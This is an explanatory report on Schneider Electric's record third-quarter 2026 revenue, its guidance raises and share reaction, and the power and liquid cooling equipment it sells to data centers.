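# Schneider Electric's record third quarter of 2026 and the data center boom

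## What does Schneider Electric sell, and how does it count its sales?

Schneider Electric is a French company that makes equipment and software for distributing, backing up and controlling electricity. It is based in Rueil-Malmaison, just outside Paris, and has about 160,000 employees. According to Quartr's *Schneider Electric Q3 2026 earnings summary*, the company dates back to 1836, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was a record €11.46 billion, with data centers leading the growth.

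Schneider Electric (2026) reported revenue of €40,152 million for 2025, its first year above €40 billion. On the February 2026 results call, chief executive Olivier Blum said revenue was about €5 billion when he joined the company 32 years earlier (Stock Alarm, *Q4 2025 Earnings Conference Call*). Some of the growth since then came from buying other companies, including AVEVA, which makes software for factories, process plants and utilities.

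Schneider Electric made its name with fuses and circuit breakers and now supplies data centers with cooling units, server racks and power distribution equipment, Parodi (2026) reported for Reuters. The change is partly in who the customers are, since data centers also need circuit breakers, and at the end of 2025 they ordered electrical panels heavily, among other equipment. Other products are newer to the range. In October 2024, the company announced that it was buying Motivair, whose liquid cooling carries heat away from computer chips with fluid instead of air (Schneider Electric, 2024). By February 2026, data centers and networks accounted for about 30% of the company's orders, according to Parodi. Much of what follows depends on the difference between orders and revenue.

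### Four ways to divide the same revenue

Schneider Electric splits its revenue by business, end-market, type of sale and region. Each split covers the whole company, so every euro is counted once in each.

Schneider Electric has two businesses, Energy Management and Industrial Automation. Energy Management, which covers power distribution, backup power and data center cooling, brought in €33,130 million in 2025, more than four fifths of the total. Industrial Automation, which sells controls, drives and software for factories and process plants, brought in €7,022 million.

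End-markets are groups of customers:

- Data Center and Networks combines what the company calls the "pure" data center segment with Distributed IT, meaning power equipment for smaller and more scattered computer systems, some of it for consumers.
- Buildings runs from homes to hospitals, hotels and shops.
- Industry covers machine builders and manufacturers as well as chemical plants, mines and chip factories.
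- Infrastructure is mostly power grids, water and transport.

On the February call, Blum said each of the three largest of these made up roughly a third of revenue, and Infrastructure close to 15%. Those shares add up to about 115%, so the three largest must average nearer 28% each.

By type of sale, Products made up 47% of Schneider Electric's 2025 revenue, Systems 34%, and Software and Services 19%. Products are catalogue items such as circuit breakers. Systems are engineered for a particular project, such as a prefabricated power room that arrives at the site largely complete. Software and Services includes AVEVA's subscriptions and the work of technicians who install and maintain equipment. Systems earn a lower margin than Products or Software, and Schneider Electric calculated that their faster growth made its 2025 operating profit €243 million lower than if all sales had grown at the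 same pace.

Schneider Electric classifies each sale by business, end-market, type of offering and region. A prefabricated power room for a data center in Texas counts under Energy Management, Data Center and Networks, Systems, and North America. In early 2026 an infrastructure customer in France renewed a multi-year AVEVA subscription, and that revenue counted under Industrial Automation, Infrastructure, Software and Services, and Europe. The businesses don't correspond exactly to the end-markets. Schneider Electric's *Half Year 2026 Results* (2026) lists data center customers among the reasons for Industrial Automation's growth in the United States, so Energy Management's sales can't be used as a measure of data center sales, even though they include most of them.

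The company also gives much more detail for some breakdowns of its sales than for others. In its releases for the first half of 2026, it reported sales by business and region in millions of euros, and by type of sale in percentages. It described end-markets only in words, such as "strong double-digit" growth. Data centers are an end-market, so the boom shows up mainly in these descriptions.

### The regions changed in 2026

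Until the end of 2025, the four regions were North America, Western Europe, Asia Pacific and Rest of the World. On 1 January 2026, the company switched to new regions that match how it now runs itself. Blum said on the February call that the reason was speed, and that each region should have its own local research, supply chain and sales staff. He said the company aims to make 90% of what a region sells within that region.

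The company announced the change in December 2025 at its Capital Markets Day, an event for investors. A follow-up notice from Schneider Electric (2026) mentions the four new regions but doesn't list the countries in them. The commentary in the company's 2026 releases shows which region each of the main countries is now in.

| Region | Countries and areas in the company's commentary | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Share |
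|---|---|---|---|
| North America | United States, Canada, Mexico | €8,312 million | 39% |
| Europe | France, Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom, Netherlands, Portugal, the Nordic countries, Central and Eastern Europe | €5,305 million | 25% |
| China and East Asia | China, Japan, Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | €3,796 million | 18% |
| South Asia and International | India, Australia, the Middle East (with Türkiye), Africa, South America | €3,813 million | 18% |

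"East Asia" also includes Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, where several of the large data center projects are.

Older regional figures aren't directly comparable with these because the regions have changed. India and Australia used to be grouped with China in Asia Pacific and are now in a different region, while Central and Eastern Europe moved from Rest of the World to Europe. Asia Pacific grew 5.8% organically in the last quarter of 2025 and China and East Asia grew 14.2% in the first quarter of 2026, but part of that gap comes from the change in which countries are counted. Growth in China did speed up between those quarters, though the two regional figures don't show by how much. North America is the safest region to compare across the change, since the commentary covers the same three countries before and after. For the other regions, the company has published unaudited recast figures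 for 2023 to 2025.

### From an order to revenue

Schneider Electric often refers to "demand" in its releases without formally defining it, but it usually means incoming orders. The best evidence is *First Quarter 2026 Revenues* (2026), which explains that growth in data center demand looked weaker than it might have because one particularly large order was "booked" a year earlier. That order could distort the comparison only if demand counts orders. Similarly, the company wrote in its February results release that data center demand accelerated sharply in the fourth quarter, and Hilary Maxson, then chief financial officer, told analysts that orders had clearly accelerated. In the company's outlook, however, "strong market demand" seems to mean little more than good business conditions.

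The company rarely gives an exact figure for demand. "Double-digit" growth can be anything from 10% to 99%, and "triple-digit" growth means orders at least doubled.

Once the company accepts an order, the order joins the backlog, the total of orders that have not yet become revenue. In a hypothetical example, a customer orders €100 million of equipment in March 2026, for delivery in four equal parts over 2027.

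| Quarter | Counts as demand | In the backlog at the end of the quarter | Counts as revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | €100 million | €100 million | 0 |
| Each later quarter of 2026 | 0 | €100 million | 0 |
| January–March 2027 | 0 | €75 million | €25 million |
| April–June 2027 | 0 | €50 million | €25 million |
| July–September 2027 | 0 | €25 million | €25 million |
| October–December 2027 | 0 | 0 | €25 million |

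The order raises demand for one quarter but adds no revenue until the following year. It also makes demand growth in the first quarter of 2027 look weaker, because that quarter is compared with a base that includes the €100 million. But a circuit breaker from the catalogue may turn into revenue within days of being ordered. That is one reason why demand and revenue differ most in businesses with big projects. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, Schneider Electric had strong demand from process industries and chip makers, but its sales to them slipped slightly because they had ordered less in the first half of 2025.

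At the end of 2025 the backlog stood at €25,362 million, up from €21,420 million a year earlier and equal to about seven and a half months of 2025 revenue. Energy Management accounted for €21,340 million of it. The release does not state total orders for 2025, but a backlog grows with new orders and shrinks as they turn into revenue, so we can roughly estimate them at around €44 billion, against revenue of €40 billion. The true number was probably higher. Cancellations and exchange rates also affect the backlog, and Maxson said on the call that the backlog grew 18% despite a drag from currencies. An order in dollars loses value in euros when the dollar falls.

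### Organic growth

Exchange rates do the same to revenue, so the company emphasizes organic growth, which excludes the effects of currency changes and of businesses bought or sold.

Suppose a European company sells only in the United States. Last year it sold $110 million of equipment, worth €100 million at $1.10 to the euro. This year it sells $121 million, 10% more, but the dollar has weakened to $1.21 per euro, so those sales are still worth €100 million. The company has also bought a smaller firm, which adds €5 million in sales. Its reported sales are therefore €105 million, up 5%. Its organic growth is 10%, because that measure excludes the effects of exchange rates and acquisitions.

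In the first quarter of 2026, Schneider Electric's revenue grew by 11.2% organically but only 4.7% as reported. Exchange rates reduced revenue by €623 million, mostly because the dollar, rupee and yuan weakened, while acquisitions net of disposals added €92 million. The published percentages don't sum to the reported growth, apparently because the company adjusts for currency before it calculates organic growth. Revenue a year earlier was about €9.33 billion, or about €8.71 billion at 2026 exchange rates, and the organic figure matches growth from this lower base.

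Organic growth includes price increases. If the company charges 3% more for the same number of circuit breakers, that counts as 3% organic growth. In the first half of 2026, higher prices contributed to organic growth, but larger volumes contributed more. In countries with very high inflation, such as Argentina and Türkiye, the company treats a technical accounting adjustment for inflation as a currency effect, but still counts its own price increases as organic growth.

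Schneider Electric treats an acquired company's revenue as an acquisition effect for twelve months, then includes it in the organic figures. It began to include Motivair in its accounts in March 2025, so Motivair has been fully part of the organic comparison since the second quarter of 2026. Growth in Motivair's liquid cooling sales now raises Schneider Electric's organic growth.

### Adjusted EBITA

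The company's main measure of profit is adjusted EBITA. EBITA is earnings before interest, taxes and amortization. Amortization here is the gradual write-down of intangible assets, such as technology and customer relationships, that came with acquired companies. The adjusted figure also excludes restructuring costs and a line of other operating items, which includes acquisition costs and some legal provisions.

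In 2025, Schneider Electric had a gross profit of €16,895 million after the cost of making and delivering what it sold. Selling, administration, research and other support functions cost €9,375 million, leaving adjusted EBITA of €7,520 million, or 18.7% of revenue. The adjusted figure excludes €287 million of restructuring costs and €77 million for the other items. Subtracting these gives EBITA of €7,156 million. Amortization, interest, tax and several smaller items, including a €388 million write-down of investments in other companies, brought net income down to €4,163 million.

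Adjusted EBITA is useful for comparing ordinary operations from year to year, but it leaves out real costs that have been growing. Restructuring cost €141 million in 2024 and twice that in 2025, and in July 2026 Schneider Electric expected around €450 million for the year. The increase from 2025 to 2026 alone equals roughly 40 basis points of margin (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). At the time, the company was promising to raise its adjusted margin by 70 to 100 basis points organically. Counting restructuring would remove a fair part of that improvement.

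In 2025, Energy Management earned a margin of 21.8% and Industrial Automation earned 14.2%, before €709 million of central costs that are not assigned to either business.

Schneider Electric reports revenue every quarter but profit only every half year. Its *2025 Full Year Results* (2026) page lists "Revenues" for the first and third quarters and "Results" for the half year and full year. The latest profit figure available to investors in October 2026 was therefore for January to June, when adjusted EBITA was €4,093 million, a margin of 19.3%. The company will report third-quarter profit only as part of the second half, in its full-year results.

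## What did it report for the third quarter of 2026, and how did investors respond?

Schneider Electric published its sales for July to September on 16 October 2026, almost two weeks before the date it had set in July. Revenue was €11.46 billion, up 17.9% as reported and 16.9% organically, according to Quartr. Analysts had expected about €11.13 billion on average, so revenue beat the forecast by roughly €330 million, or 3%. The company also raised its full-year targets for the second time in under three months. The shares opened higher that morning and then fell.

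Both businesses grew. The figures for 2025 come from Quartr's *Schneider Electric (SU) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025).

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Reported growth | Organic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Management | €8,039 million | €9,615 million | +19.6% | +18.8% |
| Industrial Automation | €1,682 million | €1,845 million | +9.7% | +8.1% |
| Total | €9,721 million | €11,460 million | +17.9% | +16.9% |

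Energy Management accounted for €1,576 million of the €1,739 million increase, about nine tenths, and grew slightly faster than in the second quarter. Industrial Automation's organic growth slowed from 11.0% to 8.1%. That business is hard to judge on a single quarter because its sales vary with the renewal dates of AVEVA's multi-year software contracts. In the second quarter, renewals in Sweden, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain lifted its growth in Europe, while its sales in France slipped, partly because of renewal timing.

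### Why organic growth was lower than reported growth

Exchange rates added €114 million to Schneider Electric's third-quarter revenue, mainly because of the yuan and the dollar. They had reduced revenue in the first quarter, and by €124 million in the second. Acquisitions and disposals slightly reduced third-quarter revenue, by €36 million.

Revenue rose by €1,739 million as reported. Without the €114 million that came from currencies, and with the €36 million added back, the organic increase was €1,661 million. That is 16.9% of last year's revenue, which would have been about €9,835 million at this year's exchange rates.

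Reported growth rose from 4.7% in the first quarter to 14.5% in the second and 17.9% in the third. Organic growth rose from 11.2% to 16.5% and then only to 16.9%, so by that measure nearly all the acceleration came in the second quarter.

### How much of a record was it?

Third-quarter sales beat the record set in the second quarter, €11,459 million, by only €1 million. If the euro had been 0.1% stronger over the quarter, that difference would have disappeared, because Schneider Electric makes about three quarters of its sales outside Europe.

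The title of DiGangi (2026), *Schneider Electric sees record-high Q3 revenue on global data center boom*, could mean that revenue was the highest for any third quarter or the highest for any quarter. Both are true, but the first is more informative. Third-quarter revenue was about 3% lower than second-quarter revenue in 2025, though exchange rates may explain part of the difference, and the two were level in 2026. The increase over a year earlier is more informative still, because it compares the same months.

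The record probably won't last long. Fourth-quarter revenue was €11,095 million in 2025, the highest of any quarter that year, so it needs to grow only 3.3% in 2026 to set another record.

### Three sets of targets in eight months

Schneider Electric's *Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) gave a first 2026 target of 10% to 15% organic growth in adjusted EBITA. The company kept that target in April, although first-quarter revenue had grown faster than the top of the range it assumed for the year. It raised the target in July and again in October.

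| Target for 2026, organic | February | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 7% to 10% | 10% to 13% | 12% to 14% |
| Rise in adjusted EBITA margin | 50 to 80 basis points | 70 to 100 basis points | 100 to 120 basis points |
| Growth in adjusted EBITA | 10% to 15% | 14% to 19% | 18% to 21% |

The third row follows from the other two. If revenue grows by 12% and the margin rises by one percentage point, from 18.7% in 2025 to 19.7%, profit grows by about 18%, which is the bottom of the October range and well above the highest growth the company expected in February.

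Schneider Electric now expects a margin of 19.7% to 19.9% for 2026, up from the 19.4% to 19.7% it expected in July. Blum is counting partly on higher prices, and the conflict in the Middle East could hurt the company, according to trend.at's *Schneider Electric hebt dank Rechenzentrenboom Ausblick an* (2026).

### What the targets leave for the fourth quarter

Organic revenue grew 15.0% over the first nine months, which is above the new target range for the full year. The target therefore implies slower growth in the fourth quarter.

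In 2025, revenue was €29,057 million in the first nine months and €11,095 million in the last three. Growth of 15.0% on the first figure is about €4,360 million. Growth of 12% on the full-year total is about €4,820 million. That leaves €460 million for the fourth quarter, or growth of 4%. If the year comes in at 14% instead, the fourth quarter has to add about €1,260 million, or 11%. (Adjusting each period for exchange rates would move these results by a few tenths of a point.)

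Schneider Electric had just grown by 16.9%, then, and its target implied growth of 4% to 11% in the following quarter.

A harder comparison explains only part of this slowdown. Growth rose from 9.0% in the third quarter of 2025 to 10.7% in the fourth, and Blum said on the February call, transcribed by Stock Alarm, that both businesses had accelerated. Over the two years to the third quarter of 2026, organic growth compounds to about 27%. If that two-year figure stayed the same in the fourth quarter, one-year growth would be about 15%, or about two points lower than in the third quarter. The top of the implied range is almost six points lower.

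Caution looks like the larger part of the explanation, because the company has set its targets low all year. In February it expected revenue to grow by at most 10%, but revenue grew 14.0% in the first half. The July target implied growth of about 6% to 12% for the second half, and third-quarter growth was well above that range.

The October increase was also modest. It raised the middle of the revenue growth forecast by one and a half percentage points, or about €600 million over the year. If the company's July forecast assumed the same growth in both remaining quarters, third-quarter revenue alone was about €750 million higher than the middle of that forecast implied. On that assumption, Schneider Electric raised its full-year forecast by most, but not all, of the extra third-quarter revenue, which means it slightly lowered what it expected from the fourth quarter.

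The orders don't suggest that a real slowdown was coming. Blum said that data center demand had grown at a triple-digit rate during the quarter and that the backlog had reached a new record, in a statement quoted by La Télé's *Schneider Electric relève ses objectifs 2026 après un trimestre record* (2026). The company also expected growth in every end-market and region in the fourth quarter.

Sales in the Middle East are too small to make the difference. They accounted for less than 5% of revenue in 2025, so even a 20% fall there would reduce the company's growth by about one point. Supply is a more plausible problem. On the July call, according to Stock Alarm's transcript, Blum said that components and memory could hold back the data center market at some point, and that the company had built up larger safety stocks. If parts arrive late, equipment ships late, and revenue expected in December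 moves into the next year.

Growth can also change quickly without a crisis. It rose by more than five points between the first and second quarters, so a six-point fall, to 11%, would be within the range of past changes. A fall to 4% would be much more unusual, and nothing in the company's description of its markets supports it. Growth at or above the top of the implied range looks more likely than growth near the bottom.

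### Why the profit target is the more interesting one

For profit, by contrast, the July target implied a smaller margin gain in the second half of 2026 than in the first. The adjusted EBITA margin rose by 120 basis points organically in the first half, and the full-year target was a rise of 70 to 100, which left about 25 to 80 for the second half.

On the July call, Philip Buller of JPMorgan asked why the company expected its margin to improve less in the second half than in the first, after originally saying the opposite, and whether it had any reason other than conservatism. Blum answered that the speed at which improvements would spread through such a large organization was hard to predict, and that the first half had finished somewhat ahead of plan. Nathan Fast, who became chief financial officer in April, said the company had considered several scenarios. He had also warned that the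 second half would face a harder comparison, because more than 70% of the 2025 savings in factories and purchasing had come in the second half of that year.

The October target implies a rise of about 80 to 120 basis points in the second half, so the bottom of the new range is roughly the top of the old one. This reflects a real change in the company's view of profit, whereas the higher revenue target mostly reflects sales already made. Managers presumably had a good idea of third-quarter profit when they raised the profit target. Investors will see the second-half figures on 18 February 2027.

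Profit growth should still slow a little. Adjusted EBITA grew by 22.1% organically in the first half, and the new target implies 14% to 20% in the second half.

### How growth becomes profit

The first half of 2026, for which Schneider Electric published a full breakdown, is the best guide to how extra sales turn into profit. Adjusted EBITA rose from €3,510 million to €4,093 million.

| What changed | Effect on adjusted EBITA | Explanation |
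|---|---|---|
| Volume | +€987 million | The company sold more |
| Industrial productivity | +€535 million | It made and bought things more cheaply |
| Net price | −€154 million | Price rises on products, less the cost of raw materials and tariffs |
| Other production costs | −€31 million | Mainly wages in factories |
| Support functions | −€377 million | Selling, administration and research |
| Mix | −€148 million | Lower-margin sales grew faster |
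| Currencies | −€173 million | Foreign profits were worth less in euros |
| Acquisitions, disposals and other items | −€56 million | |

Higher sales volume contributed the most to profit. Organic growth added about €2.6 billion to first-half revenue, of which €280 million came from higher product prices and the remaining €2.3 billion or so from selling more. That extra volume added €987 million of profit, or about €42 for each extra €100 of sales after the cost of making and delivering the goods. This was close to the company's gross margin of 42.4% a year earlier.

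Nearly all of the improvement in the adjusted margin came from support costs growing more slowly than sales. Support costs rose by 8.3% organically while revenue rose by 14.0%, so they fell from 24.3% of revenue to 23.2%. The gross margin rose by only 10 basis points.

Productivity savings were unusually high. Gael de-Bray of Deutsche Bank pointed out on the July call that the company had promised savings of €2 billion to €2.5 billion by 2030, or around €500 million a year, and had now delivered more than that annual amount in six months. He asked whether this pace would continue. Fast said it probably would not over five years, and noted that low savings in the first half of 2025 made the year-on-year comparison look better.

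#### Prices, metals and a tariff refund

Higher product prices brought in €280 million, but raw materials, especially copper and silver, cost an extra €330 million, and tariffs cost another €104 million. The result was the net loss of €154 million in the table.

The tariff figure would have been about twice as large without a refund of around €100 million. Fast confirmed to Andre Kukhnin of UBS that the figure already included the refund, and said the company had not expected it in February. The refund added almost half a percentage point to the first-half margin. Without it, the gross margin would have fallen, and the adjusted margin would have risen by about 75 basis points instead of 120.

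This makes the higher October target more impressive, if there were no further large refunds in the third quarter. Price increases seem most likely to have filled the gap. Schneider Electric raised prices at the start of the year, but the increases took time to show up in sales. Fast said that they brought in about two and a half times as much in the second quarter as in the first. Blum said that if the company could maintain the level it had reached by June, it would be well placed to cover the cost of materials and tariffs.

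#### Why big projects lower the gross margin

The mix effect of −€148 million comes mainly from the rapid growth of Systems, the company's engineered projects. These projects usually include parts bought from other companies and a good deal of assembly work. Schneider Electric sells most of them directly to the customers who will use them, and large customers can bargain over a big order in a way that someone buying a few circuit breakers can't.

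In a made-up example, a company sells €100 million of catalogue products, with a gross profit of €50 million, and €100 million of projects, with a gross profit of €30 million. Its overall gross margin is 40%. The next year, product sales grow by 10% and project sales by 30%, with the margin on each unchanged. Gross profit rises on both, from a total of €80 million to €94 million, but revenue rises to €240 million, so the overall gross margin falls to 39.2%.

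If its support costs rose from €40 million to €44 million, operating profit would rise from €40 million to €50 million, and the operating margin from 20% to 20.8%. A few large orders may need less selling and administration than thousands of small ones, which is one way that project sales can dilute the gross margin without reducing the operating margin. Schneider Electric similarly says that the growth of Systems hurt its gross margin, with a milder effect at the level of adjusted EBITA.

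Energy Management, which has most of the big data center projects, is still much more profitable than Industrial Automation. Its margin was 22.4% in the first half, up about 100 basis points organically, compared with 14.0% in Industrial Automation. Jonathan Mounsey of BNP complained on the July call that Industrial Automation's profit growth was "pretty anemic" given how strongly its sales had recovered. Fast replied that the business was on course for its target margin of 18% by 2028. For now, the overall margin benefits because Energy Management is growing faster than Industrial Automation, but the growth of projects within Energy Management reduces it.

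### Why did the shares fall?

The shares rose at the opening on 16 October and then fell, according to BFM Bourse's *Schneider Electric boudé malgré une solide copie trimestrielle*. They were down late that morning, according to finanzen.ch's *Schneider Electric-Aktie dennoch tiefer* (2026). ABC Bourse's *Schneider Electric bat tous ses records et relève ses objectifs* (2026) listed them at €254.40, down 1.4%.

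Something similar happened in October 2025, when the company reported third-quarter growth of 9.0%, against an average forecast of 8.4%, and the shares fell 2.4% that morning, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Schneider Electric beats organic growth forecast* (2025). A share price already reflects what investors expect, which may be more than the published average of analysts' forecasts. The 2026 average looks rather low. Revenue of €11.13 billion would have meant organic growth of between 13% and 14%, a clear slowdown from the second quarter, even though the company was describing a record backlog. Investors who had assumed that the second quarter's pace would continue got almost exactly what they expected.

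The targets gave such an investor a reason to sell, or at least no reason to buy, since they implied slower growth in the fourth quarter. Investors were also uneasy about AI more broadly. In July, James Moore of Rothschild & Co had told Blum that stock markets had cooled on AI in recent months, and asked whether orders as high as this year's could grow again. Another quarter of strong sales doesn't show whether they can, because revenue comes from orders that customers placed earlier. Both concerns may have contributed to the fall, but at 1.4% it was small and may not need much explanation.

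The shares had a bigger fall earlier in the month, dropping 9% after Schneider Electric announced on 5 October that it was buying PTC. PTC is an American company that makes software for engineers to design products and manage the data about them.

Buying PTC would extend Schneider's run of software purchases. In June, Schneider agreed to buy Cognite, which organizes industrial data for use with AI, for $3.1 billion. It also agreed to buy about 90% of AiDASH, which uses satellite images to help utilities spot trees and storms that threaten their lines. On the July call, Daniela Costa of Goldman Sachs asked whether investors should expect more acquisitions. Blum said most of the company's growth would come organically, because it already had much of what it needed in-house. Investors who took that as a sign of restraint had reason to be surprised by the PTC news in October.

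Investors may also have been thinking about debt. Schneider Electric's net debt rose from €13,721 million to €15,360 million in the first half of 2026, and the Cognite purchase was still to be completed. The company had promised to keep its A-grade credit ratings, which S&P and Moody's had reaffirmed after the Cognite announcement but before the PTC one.

Schneider Electric had been buying back its shares since March, paying an average of €262 up to late July. At €254.40, the shares were about 3% below that average, after the company had raised its targets twice. The 2026 targets include only completed acquisitions, so the PTC deal didn't contribute to the October increase.

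## What does a data center buy from Schneider Electric?

A data center takes in electricity at thousands of volts, feeds it to computer chips at about one volt, and then removes nearly all of it as heat. Schneider Electric sells equipment for most of the steps in between. It mainly leaves the servers and backup generators to other companies.

### From the grid to the rack

Electricity from the grid usually passes first through medium-voltage switchgear, a row of steel cabinets of switches and circuit breakers that directs power to different parts of the site. If a cable fails, a breaker cuts it off so the rest of the site keeps running. Many designs are insulated with SF₆, a very strong greenhouse gas. Schneider Electric sells switchgear without SF₆, and extended that range to 38,000 volts in September 2026 (Chakraborty, *Schneider Electric unveils power solutions for AI data centers*, 2026).

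Transformers then lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. Schneider Electric makes these transformers, but not the very large ones that connect a big site to the transmission grid. After that, low-voltage switchboards split the supply into many circuits, each with its own breaker.

The power for the computers also goes through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS. A typical UPS converts the incoming alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC), uses some of it to keep its batteries charged, and converts the rest back into AC. If the grid fails, the batteries take over without a gap. They usually last 5 to 10 minutes, long enough for generators to start, according to *Powering Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Donen and Pfeiffer for the research company Morningstar. Data centers commonly install two UPS modules for the same servers, in case one fails or needs maintenance.

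Schneider Electric's Galaxy VXL supplies up to 1.25 megawatts from one frame. A site with 100 megawatts of computers would need at least 80 frames, or 160 with a full second set. The Galaxy VXL takes up 52% less floor space than the industry average, according to TechFinitive's *The real message behind Schneider Electric and Nvidia's new blueprint*.

Power travels from the UPS to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. In older designs, a power distribution unit feeds each rack through a separate cable. Large cloud companies now prefer busways, enclosed metal bars that run above the racks. Schneider Electric sells both and is second to the French company Legrand in busways.

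Inside the rack, power supplies turn the AC into DC at about 54 volts, and a copper busbar carries it to the servers. Small converters on the circuit boards then lower the voltage for the last time. Schneider Electric doesn't make these converters, but it has developed a rack system for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single machine that fills a rack with 72 graphics processors.

Donen and Pfeiffer estimated the size of several of these markets and listed the largest suppliers in each:

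| Equipment | Estimated market | Largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| UPS | $4 billion to $7 billion | Schneider Electric, Vertiv, Eaton, ABB |
| Switchgear and distribution panels | $3 billion to $5 billion | Schneider Electric, Eaton, ABB, Siemens, Vertiv, Legrand |
| Power distribution units | $3 billion to $6 billion | Legrand, Schneider Electric, Vertiv |
| Cooling | $16 billion to $22 billion | Vertiv, Johnson Controls, Trane, Carrier, Schneider Electric, Daikin, nVent |

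Schneider Electric leads the first two markets. Cooling is probably larger than the other three markets combined, but the company competes there with the big air-conditioning makers as well as Vertiv.

Customers buy so much backup equipment because power cuts are expensive. Schneider Electric's *The hidden power infrastructure behind AI* (2026) cites a survey by the research firm ITIC in which 44% of enterprises put the cost of an hour's downtime at $1 million to $5 million. Schneider has an obvious interest in citing a high figure. A power failure while an AI model is training also loses the work done since the last saved checkpoint.

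### How much power does a rack use?

Racks for cloud computing typically use 15 to 20 kilowatts. In October 2025, Donen and Pfeiffer put a current AI rack at 132 kilowatts and cited Nvidia's expectation that this would rise to about 600 kilowatts by 2027. By the COMPUTEX trade fair in 2026, AI racks needed "hundreds of kilowatts" and were approaching a megawatt, according to Reccessary's *As AI racks approach 1 MW, Schneider Electric moves power conversion outside* (2026).

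| Type of rack | Power per rack | Racks needed for 100 megawatts of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 15 to 20 kilowatts | 5,000 to 6,700 |
| AI, 2025 | 132 kilowatts | About 760 |
| AI, Nvidia's expectation for 2027 | About 600 kilowatts | About 170 |
| Megawatt rack | 1,000 kilowatts | 100 |

The chips are a large part of the reason. *Liquid Cooling AI*, a Schneider Electric presentation by Gjesdal, compares 700 watts for Nvidia's H100 with 2,700 watts for the GB200 and calls this a fourfold rise in two years. The comparison exaggerates the change, because an H100 is one graphics processor and a GB200 combines two with a central processor. But designers are also packing chips much closer together, partly so the chips can exchange data faster.

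The amount of switchgear and UPS capacity a data center needs depends mainly on its total power, so a 100-megawatt site needs roughly the same amount whether it has 6,000 racks or 100 denser ones. AI increases Schneider Electric's sales of this equipment mostly because customers are building more total capacity. Rack density changes what they buy for the last few meters, where power enters the rack and heat leaves it.

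It also makes older buildings less useful. Most existing colocation sites, which rent out space and power, can't handle more than 20 kilowatts per rack, and converting them is difficult and expensive. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* found that most data center designs weren't ready for the GB200, and that Meta's had by far the lowest power density among the largest cloud companies. Meta had already canceled several expansions in 2022, including some under way, and chosen to build new sites instead. New sites are better for Schneider Electric than a series of upgrades because they need the full range of equipment.

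### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server turns into heat. Air can cool racks of only up to 30 or 40 kilowatts, Blum said in CRN's *Schneider Electric CEO Olivier Blum*. But Donen and Pfeiffer describe rear-door heat exchangers, which pass the hot air leaving a rack over pipes of cold liquid, as suitable for 40 to 60 kilowatts.

Liquid has a strong physical advantage over air for cooling at higher powers. To carry away 132 kilowatts while warming by 10 degrees Celsius, air would have to flow through the rack at about 11 cubic meters per second, compared with about 3 liters per second for water.

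In the usual liquid cooling system, a cold plate, which is a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits on top of each chip. Liquid flowing through the channels picks up the chip's heat. Pipes carry the warm liquid to a coolant distribution unit, or CDU, which contains pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. There the heat passes into a separate loop of water that runs through the building, without the two liquids mixing. This separation keeps dirt in the building's water out of the channels and lets the CDU control the temperature and pressure at the chips.

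The second loop carries the heat to equipment outside, often a chiller. A chiller works like a large refrigerator, using a compressor to cool the water before it returns. If the chips can tolerate warmer water, fans alone may cool it enough for part of the year, which saves electricity.

Schneider Electric already made chillers and equipment for cooling rooms with air. Motivair, based in Buffalo, New York, gave it a strong position in cooling equipment closer to the chip. Schneider Electric lists CDUs, cold plates, rear-door heat exchangers and chillers in the combined range. In December 2025, it introduced two Motivair CDUs that go in a data center's utility corridors, leaving more space among the racks for computers (Schneider Electric, 2025).

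#### What did Motivair cost, and what did it add?

Schneider Electric agreed to pay $850 million in cash for 75% of Motivair and expected to buy the remaining 25% in 2028. According to Schneider Electric's *Third Quarter 2024 Revenues* (2024), the price valued Motivair at a "mid-single digit multiple" of its projected 2025 revenue and included the value of a tax benefit.

At $850 million for 75%, Motivair was worth about $1.13 billion. If that was four to six times its projected annual revenue, the projection was roughly $190 million to $280 million, less than 1% of Schneider Electric's total revenue. Even if Motivair has tripled its sales since then, the increase would be only about €80 million to €120 million a quarter, compared with Schneider Electric's organic growth of €1,661 million in the third quarter of 2026. Motivair probably matters more for the other sales it makes possible, since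 a customer can now order power and liquid cooling from the same supplier.

On the July 2026 call, transcribed by Stock Alarm, Blum said developing competitive liquid cooling in-house would have taken four or five years. Motivair made 95% of its sales in North America when Schneider Electric bought it. Schneider Electric has since prepared factories in Conselve, Italy, and Bangalore, India, to make coolant distribution units (CDUs) for other regions.

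Rivals have also used acquisitions to enter this market. Eaton agreed to buy Boyd's thermal business for $9.5 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Schneider Electric's $2.3 Billion in AI Power and Cooling Deals Sends Message*. That is more than eight times Motivair's implied value, though Boyd's business was also much larger. Schneider Electric bought Motivair earlier and had to build up more of the manufacturing itself.

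Cooling equipment is a riskier business for Schneider than most of its power equipment. Donen and Pfeiffer point out that a factory that makes switchgear for data centers can also sell it to hospitals or chemical plants, while cooling equipment is more specific to data centers. If construction slowed sharply, the Motivair factories would have fewer other customers.

### Why do customers buy rooms from a factory?

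Schneider Electric can deliver this equipment as separate cabinets or already assembled in prefabricated modules. A power module usually contains switchboards, a UPS, batteries and controls inside a steel enclosure. Workers install, wire and test the equipment in a factory. A truck then brings the module to the site, where electricians connect it to the electricity supply and the server hall. Cooling modules hold pumps, pipes and heat exchangers, often on an open steel frame.

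Prefabrication saves time mostly because the factory can build the power modules while the site is under construction. As an invented example, suppose the foundations and building take eight months, and installing and testing the power equipment takes another six. If electricians can start only when the building is ready, the whole job takes 14 months. With prefabrication, the factory builds the modules during the first eight months. If connecting them and running the final tests takes two months, the site is ready after 10. Real projects overlap in more complicated ways, but they save time for the same reason.

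Prefabrication also requires fewer electricians at the site, which helps when many large projects in one area compete for the same workers. An operator that uses the same module at several sites has fewer surprises, because the factory has already solved most of the problems of fitting the parts together.

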